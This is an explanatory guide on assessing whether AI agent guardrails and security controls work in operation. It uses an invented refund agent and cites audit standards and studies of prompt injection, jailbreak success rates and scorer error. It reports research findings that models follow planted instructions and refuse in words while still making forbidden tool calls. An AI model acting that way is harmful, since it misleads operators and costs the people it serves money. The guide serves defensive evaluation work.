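# How to judge whether automated AI security controls work in operation

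## What the assessor has to judge

An AI security control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm to an AI system, or harm that someone does through it. Companies put these controls around AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions as well as write text. They test the controls automatically, often every night, and report how many tests passed. An assessor, such as an internal auditor, an outside certifier or a customer's security team, then has to decide whether those results show that the controls work in live use, where strangers write the inputs and some of them are attackers.

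Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The agent receives 1,000,000 messages a month, 1,000 of which are attacks. An attack is an email whose sender wants the agent to do something the company would not allow, such as paying a refund the sender is not owed. A real operator would not know the number of attacks, but assuming one lets an assessor work out what a test result would mean for the traffic. A filter screens messages before they reach the agent. Every night a program sends the filter 600 test attacks, the filter blocks all 600, and the operator reports "100%".

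The company is invented, but Airbnb runs a similar agent. According to QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng, the agent talks to millions of customers, remembers earlier turns in a conversation and can trigger actions on customers' accounts. Airbnb's engineers combined several controls to protect it. A fixed routine cleans up disguised text before any model reads it, trained classifiers check both the customer's message and the agent's draft reply, and further measures single out repeat offenders.

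### Where the controls sit

An input filter checks a message before the agent's main model processes it, and either blocks it or lets it through. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* illustrates this with a toy support agent. A second model checks whether the customer is asking for help with maths homework, and if so, the run ends before the main model starts. Developers can also run the filter and the agent at the same time, which is faster, but the agent may have started work before the filter returns a result.

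Some input filters check for prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text it has to work on as one stream of words, so it can follow a sentence in an email as if it were an instruction. Practitioners call this indirect prompt injection when the sentence arrives inside a document, a web page or another program's output. In its guidance *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, asks operators to filter such material as rigorously as they filter what users type.

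An output filter checks what the agent is about to send, for instance for passwords or another customer's personal data. Permission limits restrict what the agent can do, regardless of what it has read. For example, the company could bar it from issuing refunds above a certain sum. An approval step holds a sensitive action until a person or a written policy accepts or rejects it. In OpenAI's guide, the run pauses when the model tries to cancel an order. Logging records what the filter blocked, what it let pass and what the agent then did, so that someone can check later, but it doesn't stop any action itself.

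A control that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags some of them is usually called a guardrail. A fixed permission limit is also a security control, but it behaves differently under test. A ceiling on refunds applies to every email in the same way, whereas a filter has to classify each email separately and can get some wrong.

A guardrail also protects only against what it checks. OpenAI warns that in a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the functions to which a developer has attached them. AWS says operators commonly check users' messages thoroughly but give little protection to retrieved documents, tool results and the agent's stored memory, which attackers target most often. If the refund agent opens attachments but its filter reads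 only the body of the email, the assessor cannot use the filter's score on email bodies to judge how well it protects against attacks in attachments.

### How a test becomes a percentage

An automated control test is a script that checks, without a person running it, whether a control is present or responds as expected. Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scheme for managing security risk, automated assessments compare a desired state or behaviour with the actual one. For example, a script can check a state by looking up whether the refund agent's filter is switched on, or check a behaviour by sending the filter an attack email and seeing whether it is blocked. Both results can appear as green ticks on the same dashboard.

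The refund agent's nightly suite is of the second sort, and it works like this:

1. Someone writes the test cases, each of which pairs an input with the result that ought to follow. Here there are 30 attack templates. A script produces 20 variants of each, which makes 600 emails, and the expected result for every one is "blocked".
2. A scheduler sends the emails to the filter, or to a copy of it outside the live system. Microsoft describes its own automated attack tests as running in non-production or controlled environments, so that end users notice nothing.
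3. The program stores what came back for each email.
4. A scorer, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a test was passed, compares each result with the expected one and records a 1 or a 0.
5. The dashboard divides the number of passes by the number of tests. The quotient is the pass rate: the share of automated tests in which the control did what the test expected.

Ready-made tools follow much the same order. Inspect, the test framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), takes a dataset of inputs and targets, sends each input to a model, can use another model to grade free-form answers against the targets, and displays the results in a viewer. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent simulates an attacker, scores each pair of attack and response, and produces a scorecard. Its main metric is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts (or of attack goals) that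 a scorer counts as successful.

The scorer for a filter can be a line of code, since the filter either blocked the email or did not. Scoring an agent's actions is harder, because someone must first decide what counts as harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) represents the scorer as a function that takes the attack and the system's response and returns 0 or 1, and notes that a person, a keyword search or another language model can fill the role. According to the paper, researchers often go straight from a loose idea such as "safety" to a table of attack success rates without saying what the rates measure.

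An attack success rate differs from the share of attacks that a filter misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a prompt that passes a filter still has to elicit something harmful. The refund agent might ignore an attack that the filter missed, or a payment limit might stop it.

A clean score can be specific to the setup tested. A developer writing on Microsoft's community site ran an automated attack scan on a small shopping assistant and got an attack success rate of 0% with the model gpt-4o-mini, 2% with llama3.1:8b and 12.5% with hermes3:3b. The hosting service changed along with the model, so the model alone may not explain the difference. The 0% applied to one combination of app, model and host, and an operator who changes any of them needs a new score.

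### In place, working, and doing some good

NIST asks an assessor to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (Pillitteri, 2022) provides procedures for determining this, which assessors can tailor to an organisation's risk tolerance.

For the refund agent, correct implementation means that the right version of the filter, with the right settings, is on every route by which an email reaches the agent. Operating as intended means that the filter stops attacks and lets ordinary mail through. The desired outcome is that everyone with a right to a refund gets one and nobody else does. A filter can be correctly implemented but not operate as intended, if someone has set its threshold so that it blocks almost nothing. It can also operate as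 intended without achieving the desired outcome, if it sorts emails well but attackers come in through the attachments.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* shows that a safeguard can be in place and still have little measurable effect. The study put seven safeguards, one at a time, between attackers and a language model. One class of attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. Five of the seven left the success rate within the margin of error of that figure, while a dedicated guard model cut it to 3%. An inventory of controls would have recorded all seven as present without showing this difference.

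FedRAMP, the American programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, applies this distinction in its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). Providers must supply evidence of implementation, which shows that a control is in place as documented, and separate evidence of effectiveness, which shows that the control produces its intended result. Assessors have matching duties. The document gives the example of a provider whose documentation states that firewall rules block certain traffic. The provider first confirms that the rules exist, preferably by letting the assessor see how the configuration reaches the firewall. The provider then shows that the firewall is blocking traffic, for instance with counts of what it blocked and what it did not.

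The example also applies to the refund agent, but attacks on the agent are harder to identify. A firewall rule defines the forbidden traffic, so anyone can check whether a packet that got through should have been blocked. No such rule separates an attack email from an angry but honest complaint. A count of blocked and unblocked emails is therefore weaker evidence than the same count for a firewall, until someone establishes which of the unblocked emails were attacks.

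The nightly suite falls between the two kinds of evidence. It proves more than checking the settings would, because the filter responded to 600 hostile emails. But it is evidence of effectiveness only to the extent that those emails resemble the ones attackers send.

Assessors have no finished rulebook for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that NIST's general catalogue of security controls can manage risk to AI systems by methods similar to those used for other software. NIST is developing AI-specific versions of the catalogue, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The unfinished project was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged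 in early 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### One night and a whole period

Financial and government auditors have worked for much longer on the related problem that a control may work on the day they visit but not at other times. They want to establish "operating effectiveness", which means that a control works as intended throughout a period of real use. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, tells auditors in its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* to consider whether a control was applied at the relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. GAO says that watching a control at work provides good evidence for that moment but "no evidence that the control was in operation at any other time".

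Reports on service companies come in two types for the same reason. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) describes the two types for reports on controls relevant to customers' accounts. A Type 1 report examines the design of controls at a point in time, and a Type 2 report also examines how they operated over a period, typically six to twelve months.

A program that applies a fixed rule, such as a ceiling on refunds or a tax calculation, works the same way each time unless someone changes it, so a few observations can show how it operates over time. GAO allows auditors to observe an automated control in only one or a few instances, provided that they also assess the controls it depends on, such as those over who can change the program. In *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, PCAOB generally expects an automated control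 to carry less risk than a manual one, on a similar condition. The case for limited testing is much weaker for a filter that sorts free text, because the filter may block one attack and pass another that makes the same demand in other words, and attackers have every reason to look for those words.

A month of perfect nightly runs is useful evidence that no change to the filter spoiled its response to the same 600 emails. The operator might also argue that these runs already cover a period. They do, but only for those emails, and live traffic changes in the meantime. AWS warns that filter settings become less effective as attack patterns and data change. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of a guardrail system in production, describes maintaining guardrails as a continuing operational process, rather than building a model once.

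The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to show that a control is not operating effectively than to show that it is. It adds that a control can be effective without working flawlessly, so the assessor of the refund agent need not require a 100% result and has some reason to look more closely at one.

### What "100%" leaves open

*Persona Guardrail* reports two error rates across various agents in production: the system wrongly blocked less than 1% of the time and wrongly allowed less than 2% of the time. It also names threats against which the results do not establish complete protection, among them indirect prompt injection and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Those figures look worse than the refund agent's and are more useful, although any rate of wrongly allowed messages depends on how someone found the attacks among them. From the refund operator's "100%"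 alone, an assessor cannot learn:

- what share of the 1,000 real attacks a month the filter catches, which is its detection rate;
- what share of harmless emails it wrongly blocks, which is its false alarm rate (a filter that blocked every email would also pass all 600 tests);
- which attackers the 30 templates stand for, what those attackers want, what access they have and how often they may try, all of which belongs in a threat model;
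- whether the developers tuned the filter on the same templates that now test it;
- whether 20 variants of one template amount to 20 pieces of evidence or to something closer to one;
- how high the failure rate could be and still be compatible with 600 passes, a matter of confidence bounds;
- whether the scorer counts a crash, a time-out or an email that never arrived as a block;
- whether the filter under test has the same version and settings as the live one, and whether the live one covers attachments and every other route to the agent;
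- whether the live filter ran all month, and whether emails waited or went straight through when it was down;
- what the agent does with an attack that gets past the filter, and whether a payment limit or an approval step then stands in the way;
- whether anyone at the company would notice a refund that an attacker had obtained.

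## Stating the claim before reading the score

The statement "the guardrail works" can't be tested because it doesn't specify what the guardrail should protect, who might attack it or how many failures the operator would accept. Almost any score seems to support it. An assessor should ask the operator to replace it with a testable claim before either of them looks at the results, because an operator who writes the claim afterwards can easily fit it to whatever the tests measured.

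The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends the same order. Developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then describe the safeguards, and then gather evidence. The institute suggests deriving the requirements from existing policies. For example, a rule against using a model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. The developer also states which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes about them. The refund company could start from its rule that customers may not claim money they are not owed.

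NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations also asks evaluators to define clear objectives first and then select benchmarks that meet them, according to Princeton University's comments on the draft. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, so a company that writes its claim first may find it needs more than a nightly test.

### A poor claim and a good one

A poor claim for the refund agent would be: "Our guardrail stops 100% of prompt injection attacks." A good one takes longer to write:

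> From 1 January to 31 March 2027 we will run email filter 3.2 and refund agent 41, with the settings we recorded on 1 January. Outsiders will try to get refunds that our policy does not allow. They can email the agent, attach files and read its replies, but they have no access to our systems. A campaign is all the emails, up to 20, that one attacker sends to get one refund. At most 1 campaign in 200 will end with us paying the refund. The filter will wrongly block at most 1 harmless email in 1,000.

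In this claim, the protected asset is the company's money, an attack succeeds when the company pays, and the unit counted is a campaign. An assessor could find evidence that this claim is false. Under the poor claim, the operator could answer any successful attack by saying that it wasn't a prompt injection, or that it came by a route the guardrail was never meant to cover.

The sentences about outsiders are the threat model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates attackers by what they can access. Some can only send prompts and read the answers. Others can send many prompts, adjusting each one to the last response, or plant text in emails and web pages that the system will read later. Insiders may be able to change the settings. An attacker can have more than one kind of access, as the refund agent's attackers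 do. They write the emails it reads, see its replies and can try again. The nightly suite sends its 600 emails regardless of the responses, so it tests the filter only against attackers who never adjust.

The claim needs to state a version and a period because test evidence goes out of date. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats evidence as valid for one configuration, population and period, and lists gradual change and adaptive attackers among the things that can invalidate it.

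Financial auditors are used to setting a tolerable failure rate in advance. A 1983 paragraph of the American sampling standard, which PCAOB has since amended, tells auditors to consider the tolerable rate of deviation from a control when they decide how many items to test. The rate has to come first because a sample alone cannot settle whether the control works well enough. PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains that a sample may contain proportionately more or fewer deviations than the whole it came from.

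The right rate depends on what a failure costs. If 200 attackers a month each run one campaign, a rate of 1 in 200 means about one wrongful refund a month. That may be tolerable if the refund is $50 but not if it is $50,000. The person responsible for the money should therefore set the figure, rather than the team that built the filter.

### What an attack success rate estimates

The filter blocked all 600 test emails, which is a fact about those emails. Saying it would also block nearly all of next month's attacks is an inference, and saying the guardrail works is a judgement. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research draw this distinction for attack success rates. They argue that when people use these rates to call one system safer than another, the evidence often doesn't support the conclusion.

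They treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a poll is an estimate of how a country will vote. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability has no definite value until someone has specified:

- the success criteria, which determine what responses count as harmful;
- the distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want each thing;
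- the conditions, which include the attackers' resources, their information and the constraints on them.

The rate also depends on how the tester combines attempts at the same goal. Suppose the tester draws a goal at random from the distribution, and let *s* be 1 if a response meets the success criteria and 0 if it does not. With one attempt per goal, the rate estimates P(*s* = 1). If the tester makes *K* attempts at each goal and counts the goal as achieved when any of them works, the rate estimates P(*s*₁ = 1 or *s*₂ = 1 or … or *s*ₖ = 1), which is at least as large and usually larger. Researchers call both an attack success rate, although in published studies it is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed.

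Chouldechova and colleagues explain the consequences with a medical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. To draw conclusions about future patients, the researchers have to ask whether the difference could be chance. They also have to ask whether "better" should mean more than survival, since the new treatment may have side effects.

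If the researchers had compared survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on the old one, the new treatment would have had an unfair advantage, because some patients die in the third year on either treatment. Enrolling more patients would not remove that advantage. The comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. A company makes the same mistake if it prefers a filter that let through 2% of attacks in a single-attempt test to one that let attackers achieve 5% of their goals with ten attempts at each.

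Their other requirement is measurement validity, which means the number has to measure what it is supposed to measure. A trial would fail this requirement if staff recorded deaths wrongly, or if many of the patients never had the disease. In AI tests, the scorer can make mistakes, and the prompts counted as attacks may not be attacks. The Microsoft researchers examined ten prompts from an earlier study that reported success rates above 80% for forbidden political activities on two OpenAI models. Complying with one of the prompts would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

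They also ran an experiment on repeated attempts. An earlier study had found that its own attack method beat a rival by 89% to 31%, but it had collected 392 responses per goal for its own method and one for the rival. The Microsoft team tested 100 harmful prompts on two versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, collecting 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

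The success rate per response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it also raised others from practically no chance to a small one, and 49 attempts are often enough for such a prompt to succeed at least once. The reported rate therefore went up even though the average response was no more harmful.

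They also gave the smaller model 160 unaltered prompts, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison, the best attack method had succeeded on 88% of prompts against that model. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent effectiveness may have come from making about 50 attempts.

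Resending the same email doesn't help an attacker get past a filter that always gives it the same verdict. But the refund agent behind the filter may respond differently each time, so a test that tries each attack on it once can miss failures that a persistent attacker would find.

### Changing the criterion or the number of attempts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices can change a result. They tried eight attack methods on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the replies in three ways. A keyword check counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. A trained classifier rated each reply's risk. A language model used written criteria to judge whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was.

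One family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under the keyword check, the highest rate of the eight families, and in 4 of 150 (2.7%) under the written criteria, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. The keyword check counted those replies as successes because they did not refuse, but they gave the attacker nothing useful. An assessor needs something like the 96.0% figure to know how often the model failed to refuse, and something like the 2.7% figure to know how often it gave harmful help.

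The procedures cannot simply be ranked from lenient to strict either, because a different attack method scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% under the written criteria.

The number of attempts mattered as much. On one model, under the written criteria, method A succeeded on 64% of requests and method B on 32%. The researchers then cut A from up to 25 responses per request to 5 and raised B from 1 to 5. A fell to 16% and B rose to 66%, so A went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The researchers also reduced A from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

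They then sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack method. With one attempt per request, none of the three procedures recorded a success. With 100 attempts per request, the keyword check recorded at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the written criteria for 50%. One researcher informally reviewed the replies and estimated the share at about 42%.

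Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or validate their language-model scorer, and they claim no statistical significance. Their models are much weaker than those a company would use today. These percentages are not a sound basis for predicting how the refund agent will do, but gaps this large justify rejecting any rate reported without its success criterion and number of attempts.

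Whether the refund company meets its own target can depend on the unit it counts. Suppose that 200 people each send five of the month's 1,000 attack emails, and five of those people get one refund each. The company said it would tolerate 1 successful campaign in 200. If each person's emails are one campaign, 5 in 200 succeeded, which is 2.5%, or five times the limit. Counting by email would give a failure rate of 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, and the company would wrongly appear to have met its target.

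### A blocked message, a harmful text and an unauthorised refund

The nightly suite records only whether the filter blocked an email. An attack that gets through may lead the agent to write something it should not, such as a refund promise. The company loses money only if the agent calls the payment function and the payment goes through. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

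A model's words don't reliably predict its actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools, such as a function that starts a bank transfer. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The models were fairly small and old, and the requests in the tool setting asked for specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

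In the same experiment, one model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. An operator could correctly report its failure rate as 11% of requests or 100% of calls, depending on the denominator.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found newer commercial models refusing in words while making the forbidden call in the same exchange. This happened 219 times across six models even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. The researchers counted every attempted call, including those that a separate enforcement layer then blocked. That layer reduced leaks of personal data, but the researchers detected no drop in how often the models attempted forbidden calls. A payment limit on the refund agent might likewise stop the money without changing the agent's behaviour. For a claim about money, the assessor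 should count payments, but blocked attempts are also worth recording because they show how much the company depends on the limit.

Even "the payment went through" needs a careful definition. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, counts an attack as successful only if the agent does exactly what the attacker asked. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that a transfer to an account other than the one the attacker specified therefore counts as a failed attack, and adds a looser measure that includes incomplete or incorrect attempts. The looser measure better reflects the harm to a company that has sent such a transfer, because it has lost the money whether or not the attacker receives it. In the same study, some trials had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent had often put off financial actions when details were missing. Similarly, a refund agent that rarely pays anyone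 would have a low attack success rate even if its security controls did not work.

Combining outcomes into one rate can hide large differences. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents and defined a successful attack before each test began. Attackers had up to 64 attempts per task. Attacks meant only to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5. Attacks meant to make the agent change something in an application succeeded on 7.90% and 28.52%, respectively. The rates for application changes matter more to the refund company, although it might also care about false promises in emails.

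A model that can detect an attack may still fail to resist it. Chen and colleagues found that in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. A filter that blocks whatever it flags avoids this problem. But an operator cannot cite a model's skill at detecting attacks as evidence that an agent built on that model will ignore them.

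The claim must also identify which component produced the result. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a guardrail's refusals from those of the model behind it. The guardrail's share was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99% in three settings that would look identical in a table of results. For the 99% result, the testers gave the guardrail the plain request behind a disguised attack, which it would never receive in live use.

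A system can be safe even when its guardrail contributes nothing, because the model may refuse by itself. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about how much harm each part prevented. That distinction matters when one part is changed. If the refund agent's model has been doing most of the refusing, and the company swaps it for a cheaper one because it believes the filter protects it, the company may lose protection it didn't know the model provided.

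### Looking for weaknesses and checking a boundary

SC Media, a security trade publication, gives the example of an agent that searches a company's internal documents. It passed a vulnerability scan, which confirmed that planted instructions could not make it run malicious code or leak passwords. It then returned classified files to people who were not allowed to see them. Nobody had tested whether the search system enforced each user's permissions.

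In a vulnerability test, the tester looks for ways to make the system do harm. A boundary test can use the same inputs, but the tester starts with a rule about who may do what and checks that the system enforces it everywhere it applies.

Suppose the refund agent may refund an order only to the customer who placed it. A customer emails to ask for a refund and gives a neighbour's order number. The email contains no hidden instructions, so the filter is right to let it through. The payment service should refuse the refund because the order belongs to someone else, but a perfect score on the nightly suite has no bearing on whether it does.

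A tester can list the cases for such a rule: the sender's own order, someone else's order, an order already refunded, an amount just above the ceiling, and several small refunds that together exceed it. SC Media warns that a series of permitted steps, like those small refunds, can add up to a forbidden result. The tester runs each case through every route, including attachments, and checks that the payment service itself refuses any refund the rule forbids. If only the model's judgement prevented such a refund, the payment service has not enforced the rule. The test also assumes that the company has identified the sender correctly, which SC Media says someone must verify first.

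The two tests need different tolerances for failure. The good claim allows a few successful campaigns, whereas a single refund to the wrong customer shows that a fixed ownership check is broken. But boundary tests cover only the rules someone thought to write down, so the company also needs vulnerability tests.

### Questions for anyone who quotes a pass rate

Apart from who the test's attackers were and whether the live system still has the version and settings tested, an assessor should ask:

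- What is the control supposed to protect, and from what harm?
- How many attempts did the attackers have at each goal?
- Who decided what would count as a successful attack, and did they decide before the test ran?
- Does a "pass" mean that the filter blocked the message, that the agent refused in words, that it never attempted the action, or that the action did not go through?
- Is the percentage a share of emails, replies, tool calls or attackers' goals, and does one success in several attempts count as a failure of the control?
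- How did the testers choose the attackers' goals, and how does the mix compare with what attackers want in live use?
- How often do the same attacks succeed, with the same number of attempts, when the guardrail is switched off?
- How much of the legitimate work did the agent complete during the test?
- Which access rules did the testers check separately, and by which routes?
- What failure rate would have been too high, and who set that figure?

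## Checking the scorer and the test inputs

The refund operator's "100%" is correct only if the scorer judged all 600 results correctly, and it is useful only if the 600 emails were a fair test of the filter. An assessor should check both before using the score in any calculation. Running more tests can't replace these checks, because a bad scorer makes the same mistakes on 60,000 results as on 600.

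A line of code scores the nightly suite. But the company's claim is about money, so suppose it also runs 10,000 simulated attacks on a copy of the whole agent. The payment record shows which refunds were paid, but whether the policy allowed a refund depends on the order and what the customer wrote. A language model therefore reads each transcript and classifies any refund as allowed or forbidden. It counts 200 forbidden refunds, a failure rate of 2%.

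### Labelling a sample that includes passes

AI scorers make mistakes in both directions. In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) reports that scorers used by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and passed harmful ones that came with disclaimers and polite wording. To measure how often this happened, the team had people grade several hundred pairs of prompts and replies, using the same written criteria as the scorers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. Its guide leaves out safeguard testing, but this advice applies there too.

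The sample must include results that the scorer passed. Suppose reviewers read the 200 reported failures and confirm 190. If they stop there, the scorer looks 95% accurate. They then read 1,000 of the 9,800 apparent passes, chosen at random, and find 13 forbidden refunds that the scorer missed. At that rate, there are about 127 among all 9,800. The total number of failures is therefore about 317, or 3.2%, rather than the 2% the company reported.

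The same labels give the scorer's two error rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the scorer reports as failures. Here it is 190 out of 317, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of real passes that the scorer records as passes. Here it is 9,673 out of 9,683, or 99.9%.

The estimate is rough. If the reviewers had happened to find 8 or 18 missed refunds instead of 13, the failure rate would have been 2.7% or 3.7%. Reviewers may also want to read extra transcripts of the kinds that are hardest to judge. This is a good way to find mistakes, but they must then weight the results, or the error rates will describe only the hard cases.

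In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed checked their scorer on a sample weighted this way. One of them labelled 618 replies without seeing the scorer's verdict or knowing which safeguard was in use. If those labels are correct, the scorer found 69% of the successful attacks in the sample, and 85% of the successes it reported were real. The sample contained a high share of hard cases, so these figures don't describe the whole study. Still, when the researchers replaced the scorer's labels with the human ones, the measured attack success rate rose by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

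When they sent their scorer the same prompt twice, the verdict also changed in 4.7% of pairs. They therefore scored each reply five times and took the majority verdict, which reduces this noise but does not remove mistakes the scorer makes every time. In a sample of 80 replies on which all five verdicts agreed, the human labeller disagreed with the scorer's verdict on 17.

Two people who know the company's refund policy should label the transcripts separately, without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and then settle their disagreements. Someone who doesn't know the policy may label them no more accurately than the scorer. RAND, an American research organisation, found that an automated grader in several cases matched or beat people who were not experts in the subject.

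Reviewers should also question the expected results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the marking key of τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, contained wrong answers, so agents lost marks for tasks they had done properly. When the Princeton researchers read the transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores had not revealed. Scoring errors can also favour the agent. NIST found that in at least 4.8% of logs from one of its own cybersecurity benchmarks, the scorer gave the agent credit for crashing the target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

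These measurements apply only to the version of the scorer that was tested. Song explains that Microsoft's team identifies a scorer by many of the things that might change its verdicts, including its instructions, grading criteria, underlying model and temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), and stores accuracy results under that identity. If the refund company has since switched its scorer to a newer model, the 60% and 99.9% no longer apply, even if the grading criteria are the same.

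### Results without a verdict

Sometimes a scorer returns no verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge 8,003 replies, and it refused to score 240 of them (3%). Refusals were most common where attacks had succeeded, because language models trained to avoid harmful material sometimes decline to grade it. A scorer from another developer judged all 240 and classified 167 as successful attacks.

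If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the refusals as safe, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every defence except the guard model. The guard model, the only strong safeguard of the seven, blocked almost everything before it reached the scorer, so it had no refusals under the main attack. Counting refusals as safe would therefore have made the weak safeguards look closer to the strong one than they were.

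The refund company's nightly suite could go wrong in a simpler way if its script records "blocked" whenever an email fails to reach the agent for any reason. Suppose 48 of the 600 emails timed out one night and the filter blocked the other 552. The script would record 600 blocks, but the 48 timeouts are no evidence that the filter can recognise an attack.

The assessor should ask for separate counts of blocks, misses, time-outs, crashes and scorer refusals. They should then calculate the pass rate twice, counting every missing verdict first as a failure and then as a pass. Here the range is 92% to 100%. Alotaibi and Ahmed reported such ranges, including 66% to 75% for attacks on the model without any safeguard. If the range is too wide to decide the claim, someone has to rerun the missing cases or judge them by hand.

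### Correcting a failure rate for scorer error

If the scorer's error rates stay the same, an assessor can use them to correct later results without having people label 1,200 transcripts after every run. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI scorers.

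A scorer's reported failures consist of the real failures it catches and the real passes it wrongly flags:

> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a later run again shows 2% failures. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%, the true rate is (0.02 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.019 / 0.599, or about 3.2%.

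When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. At 99% the same calculation gives 1.7%, and at 98% it gives zero. Small samples are not enough to distinguish between these specificities. A scorer with a specificity of 99% has a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on 100 real passes. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid test found HIV in 5.3% of a group of pregnant women. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

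The formula divides by zero when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. A scorer with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 40% flags 60% of real failures and 60% of real passes, so its reports contain no information about the true rate. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in either measure produce large errors in the result.

The formula can also give an impossible failure rate, such as about −1.8% when the observed rate is 2% and the specificity is 97%. A scorer that wrongly flags 3% of passes should report at least about 3% failures, so either the error rates are wrong for this run or chance affected the result. The formula also cannot correct a perfect score, because with no observed failures it returns zero or a negative number, however many failures the scorer missed. Finding those missed failures requires people to read the apparent passes.

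Error rates measured on one system may not hold for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI scorers mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one scorer, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Also in biology, a comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models produced a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. The refund company could make the same mistake when it replaces filter 3.1 with 3.2, because the scorer may be worse at judging the attacks that still get through. Each new version needs at least a small labelled sample of its own.

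### Familiar attacks and harder ones

A guardrail that does well on well-known attacks can still do badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and Young created the other 145 for the study. Each model decided once per prompt whether to refuse or allow it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts was about 8 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

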